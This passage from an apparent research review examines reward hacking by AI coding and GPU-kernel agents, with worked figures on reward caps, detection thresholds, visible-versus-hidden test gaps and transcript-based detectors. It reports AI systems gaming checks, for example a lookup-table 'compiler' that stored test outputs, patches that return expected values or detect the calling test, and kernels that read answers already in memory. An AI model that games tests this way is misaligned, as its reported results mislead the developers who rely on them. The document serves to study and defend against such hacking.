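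Capping the speedup used in the score can matter more when the model has several attempts. Baronio and colleagues gave their model four attempts per task during training. Each attempt earned its own score plus the scores of later attempts, multiplied by 0.4 for each step between them. If the fourth attempt scored 18.3 because of a false speedup of 18, the first would earn an extra 0.4³ × 18.3, or about 1.17, even if its own kernel was wrong. A correct kernel earns the same amount for running at 87% of the reference speed. Capping the speedup at 3 would reduce the extra reward to 0.21.

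### How good a check has to be

A cap also reduces the share of exploits that a check needs to catch. Suppose that an exploit earns F if it goes unnoticed and nothing if a check detects it, which happens with probability d. An honest attempt earns H with probability p and otherwise nothing. The exploit has the lower average reward when

d > 1 − pH/F

The table applies this to a false speedup at the limit and a real speedup of 1.2. For the first three rewards, it assumes a correct kernel earns 1 point plus the speed term. For Yang and colleagues' steps, it assumes failed honest attempts compile and earn 0.2.

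| Reward | Detection needed if honest attempts always work (%) | Detection needed if 30% work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AMDKernelVault | 59 | 88 |
| Clipped logarithm | 75 | 92 |
| Cap of 3 | 45 | 84 |
| S-shaped curve | 40 | 82 |
| Steps | 0 | 56 |
| No cap, false 18× | 92 | 98 |

DeepReinforce reported a "detection accuracy" of over 60%. If this meant that its checker caught 60% of hacks, that rate would be enough for a model whose honest kernels always work under a cap of 3, but not without a cap. On harder tasks, where only 30% of honest attempts work, it would be too low even with the cap. This agrees with Baronio and colleagues' observation that models hack when tasks are too hard for them. A check that works well at the start of training can therefore become inadequate when the developer adds harder tasks.

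Developers need a good check for disguised library calls whatever the cap on speedup. If a correct kernel earns 1 point plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3, an undetected library call that matches the reference's speed earns 2. When honest attempts reach a speedup of 1.2 but work only 30% of the time, the check has to catch more than 67% of library calls to make them earn less on average than honest attempts. This figure is the same for any cap between 1.2 and 100.

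### What to do with an implausible speedup

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, trained models to write kernels for GPUs made by NVIDIA and the Chinese company Moore Threads. Their system checks correctness before speed and classifies each program's result as a compilation failure, a crash, a wrong answer, cheating, or a valid timing. They treat abnormal speedups as failures because an implausible speedup may mean that something is wrong.

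Unlike a cap, this ranks a false 100× speedup below every correct kernel. But the limit has to be high enough to allow real improvements, which can be as large as the 64-fold speedup from the diagonal matrix. A model could also learn to keep its false speedups just under the limit, for instance by hiding only part of the work.

Failing every abnormal result also penalizes legitimate kernels for faulty timings. Li and colleagues repeat the test on a second GPU, which separates many faulty timings from reproducible speedups. When a hardware or software fault, such as a GPU failure, prevents a verdict even after a retry, Yang and colleagues leave the program out of the update. They also exclude it from the group's mean and standard deviation, so it doesn't affect the other programs' advantages. Combining these ideas would be better than relying on a limit alone. The developer would time a suspicious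 program again, examine its code if the speedup persists, and give it zero only if there is evidence of cheating.

Repeating the measurement is especially important when a system reuses old results. Tehrani and colleagues store each kernel's score and reuse it when the model writes the same code again, ignoring differences in comments and spacing. About 16% of evaluations used a stored score, which saved 228 hours of testing over three weeks. But a score based on a random timing error would also be reused, so the model would earn the false reward every time it wrote that kernel, as it would with a deliberate exploit. Taking the median of 100 timed runs makes a large error unlikely.

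### How much of the improvement comes from the cap?

Developers usually add a reward cap and better checks together, so their results do not show what the cap contributed. Li and colleagues corrected the timer, added a checker model and a database of hacks, and smoothed the rewards. Correcting the timer directly removed the trick used in 82 programs, but no comparable result shows the effect of smoothing alone. Tehrani and colleagues likewise combined a bounded reward with two exploit checks.

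AMDKernelVault addresses the cap most directly and reports low sensitivity to it, but the supporting table is qualitative and does not show how much correctness, speed or hacking changed. Low sensitivity would be unsurprising for legitimate kernels, because raising the cap from 1.5 to 2 only moves the speedup at which it applies from 4 to about 5, and few kernels are that fast. Even in *CUDA-L1*'s final results, which include some very large speedups, three quarters of the programs were at most 2.25 times as fast as the reference. A cap could still matter a great deal when an exploit gets past the checks.

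*Kevin* offers some evidence that training can go well without a cap on the reward. After training with an uncapped reward and strict rules against PyTorch calls, the share of test tasks with a correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, using 16 series of eight attempts per task. The average speedup of the best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10, counting unsolved tasks as zero. This low average shows no sign of the enormous false speedups in *CUDA-L1*. But training lasted only 80 updates, and Baronio and colleagues did not compare it with a capped version.

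The developers varied the reward for correctness. When they raised it from 0.3 to 1, the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored speedups less, and its reward eventually fell. When they removed it and rewarded only the speedup of correct programs, the reward stopped improving. These were small experiments, and they concern the balance between correctness and speed, both of which the developers wanted.

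A direct test would be to train the same model with caps of 1.5, 3 and 10 and with no cap, keeping the exploit checks the same. The developers would leave one known flaw in the training timer, such as ignoring extra streams, and use a corrected timer to count how many programs exploited it. Several runs at each setting would show whether a lower cap prevents the exploit, delays it, or only makes the reported speedups look more reasonable.

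## Audits of training tasks and finished coding agents

Outside researchers rarely see a model's training rewards, so they look for hacking in its finished work. They compare an agent's score on tests it can see with its score on hidden tests, read transcripts of its sessions, or attack the grading tests to find out which wrong programs pass.

### Visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has a written specification and an average of 59 tests that the agent can run while it works. Another 93 or so hidden tests combine the same features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The gap is

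Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each s is the share of tests the program passes. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so it is a bounded signal, and a large gap shows that an agent can satisfy it without producing a program that works.

Zhao and colleagues tested existing coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, without training them. A search program repeatedly prompted each agent for a new version of its code, and two of the three search methods used the visible score to choose which version to keep or build on. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

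| Program | Visible tests passed (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, lookup table | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| C compiler, earlier version from the same search | 53 | 43 | 10 |
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8 | 83.3 | 14.5 |

The lookup table is plainly reward hacking. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and produced code that printed the stored output. Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines earlier in the search, but the search selected the lookup table because it passed more visible tests. As with false speedups, a cap on the pass rate could at best have made the two programs tie.

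The database is harder to classify. Each of its routines worked alone, but the routines shared no information, so queries that combined them failed. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between scores on the two sets of tests as reward hacking, since a program that meets the specification should pass both. But they say this agent was not hacking deliberately, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare overall.

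Ordinary mistakes also produce a gap, even without any attempt to game the tests. If a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time and each hidden test combines five features, the program passes about 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the hidden tests, which is 18 points below its 95% rate on single features.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, using a test set other than SpecBench that contains only valid programs. The compiler still had a gap on SpecBench, and nearly all its failures on the hidden tests came from accepting invalid programs it should have rejected. A small gap can also be misleading, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

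### Adding more visible tests

If agents neglect whatever the visible tests leave out, broader tests might help. Zhao and colleagues compared the usual single-feature tests with a larger set that also combined features, and with a set whose combinations were about as hard as the hidden ones. Adding combined tests cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that broader tests help an agent that could have written the shared code but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too difficult for the agent.

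The hidden score would measure progress better than the gap here, because the new tests also change the visible score. Suppose a program passes every single-feature test and 65% of the hidden tests, a gap of 35 points. The researchers then add an equal number of combined tests, as hard as the hidden ones. The unchanged program passes 65% of these, so its visible score drops to 82.5% and the gap halves to 17.5 points. The fall to 9 points is larger than that, so the agent may well have improved. But the database task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points, so a single test could account for the difference.

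### Attacking the tests

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often test suites accept wrong programs, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. For each task, a language model received the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the correct fix. It then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

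Rajan ran the patches and compared each passing patch with the correct fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the correct fix on at least one input.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks (%) | Tasks where the difference affects an input described in the bug report (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
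| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the correct fix | 32.0 | 10.2 |

One patch returned the value that a test expected. Another looked up which function had called it and behaved differently for two of the test functions. The stricter right-hand column matters because a patch that differs from the official fix may be a valid alternative.

The first version of the audit, from June 2026, gave a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered it after finding that the attacker had only reproduced the correct fix on three of the 14 tasks first counted as hackable. The 49 tasks in the sample come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects. Even if the sample were random, 11 hackable tasks out of 49 would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 36%. In R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks were hackable.

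These tasks are graded pass or fail, so there is no partial credit to bound. The exploits also pass a correctness gate that relies on the same tests. If a developer put a speed bonus behind that gate, a model using the exploits could earn it too.

Models do not necessarily hack a task that can be hacked. Rajan examined sessions from SWE-smith, a public collection. Its developers had kept only sessions whose patches passed the tests, and had used them to fine-tune a model. Of 873 patches that differed from the correct fix, a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong. With two model reviewers, the figure was 6.4% if both had to agree and 10.5% if either was enough. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, 9 of 112 tasks were hackable, but Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones from the five leading models he checked.

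Even a rare exploit matters in reinforcement learning. A model that used an exploit in 1% of its answers would have a 99% chance of using it at least once in the roughly 480 answers per problem that Chambon and colleagues sampled. It is uncertain how much this harms the model. Rajan makes no claim about the harm, but cites a GRPO experiment in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

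Repairing the tests can introduce new errors. When a language model wrote tests to block the exploits, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. Training with such tests would penalize correct programs. In a separate run, a model acting as judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan's remedy is to run every new test on both the correct fix and the exploit, and keep it only if the fix passes and the exploit fails.

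### Recognising a hack in a transcript

Some hacks cause no test to fail, so developers often ask a language model to read the transcript. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this approach on 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 268 with a hack and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and three software engineers checked them.

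GPT-5.2, the best model tested, scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare them in groups. Deshpande and colleagues call this the detection rate, but it is not the share of hacks caught. It is a macro F1 score, the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked sessions and one for honest ones. For each class,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of sessions labelled as that class that really belong to it, and recall is the share of that class that the model found. Very different detectors can get the same score, as this calculation with the benchmark's overall mix of sessions shows.

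| Imagined detector | Hacks caught (%) | Honest sessions cleared (%) | Macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Never raises a false alarm, misses most hacks | 12.5 | 100 | 45 |
| Never raises a false alarm, misses fewer | 35 | 100 | 63 |
| Equally accurate on both classes | 63 | 63 | 63 |

A score of 45% is therefore worse than a coin toss on this mix, and 63% could mean that the detector catches only about a third of hacks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms when it judged sessions one at a time, but it missed most hacks. By the earlier calculation, a check on speedups capped at 3 has to catch 84% of false speedups when honest attempts work 30% of the time. Newer models may do better than those of January 2026, but a developer needs to know how often they catch the exploit in question, which an F1 score does not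 show.

Comparing sessions helped every model. The models named the type of hack more accurately when 90% of the sessions in a group were honest than when only 25% were. If that also holds during training, detection will get worse as an exploit spreads. The models also often took a user's acceptance of a hacked solution as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### False speedups found by search

In February 2025 Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which searched for fast kernels by having existing language models write and revise them, without training the models. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, but outside analysts could not verify them. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness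 check.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a similar trick among common hacks, in which the kernel does nothing and the checker reads an answer already in memory. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) attributes this to the order in which the checker runs the reference solution and the kernel. Baronio and colleagues had to reverse that order when they trained Kevin.

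In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana researchers Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) later ran a new search on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13. After they removed tasks with design flaws, the average was 1.49. Two of their example kernels from the flawed tasks had speedups of 51 and 124. If both counted towards the first average, they added 0.87 to it. Capping each speedup at 3 would have reduced that to 0.03 and made the average more realistic, but it wouldn't have made either kernel more useful.

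The fall to 1.49 reflects both cheating and the removal of tasks with inefficient reference code. Lange and colleagues removed nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, most of them because a language model judged the reference inefficient. They excluded the diagonal-matrix task, the source of the 51-fold speedup, because its reference was wasteful. DeepReinforce's model had also found a real shortcut on that task.

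A kernel can also be faster in isolation but not help the full program. In an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up individual kernels, then put those kernels into complete training programs. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster alone but the full program failed or was no faster. They count all of these as hacking, which is probably too broad. If an operation takes 5% of the running time, making it 1.2 times as fast speeds up the whole program by only 0.8%, which timing noise can easily hide. Kernels that worked only for a narrow range of input sizes were clearer cases of hacking.

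The AI evaluation organisation METR reported in June 2025 that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the evaluation environment in its research-engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent replication attempt, focused on the task its author considered most hackable, shortening the running time of a fine-tuning script. An agent that can interfere with the timing can improve its score without making the script faster.

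In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) use hardware limits to catch impossible results. If a task has to move 3 gigabytes of data through memory that carries 3,000 gigabytes per second, no kernel can finish it in less than a millisecond. A measured time of 0.05 milliseconds then means that the kernel skipped work or the timer failed. Unlike a cap, this limit exposes the false result without reducing real speedups, however large. Cheats within the limit can still pass this check, so a language model also reviews the code. Without these checks, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as high.

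### Tracing a hack to a training reward

Kernels that reuse the reference's answer have appeared both during training and in searches that did not change the model's weights, so finding this trick in a finished agent is weak evidence of how the agent was trained. The model may have learned it through reinforcement learning, seen it in example code, or worked it out during the task.

Testing a model before and after reinforcement learning helps narrow down the causes of its exploits. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. Such a comparison cannot separate the effect of a compile bonus from that of a speed bonus or a weak test, which requires training runs that differ only in the reward.

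Developers can often trace a hack more easily than outside auditors who receive only the finished model, because developers see scores change during training. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a run in which the Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The developers suspected a hack because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and they soon found and fixed the main exploit.
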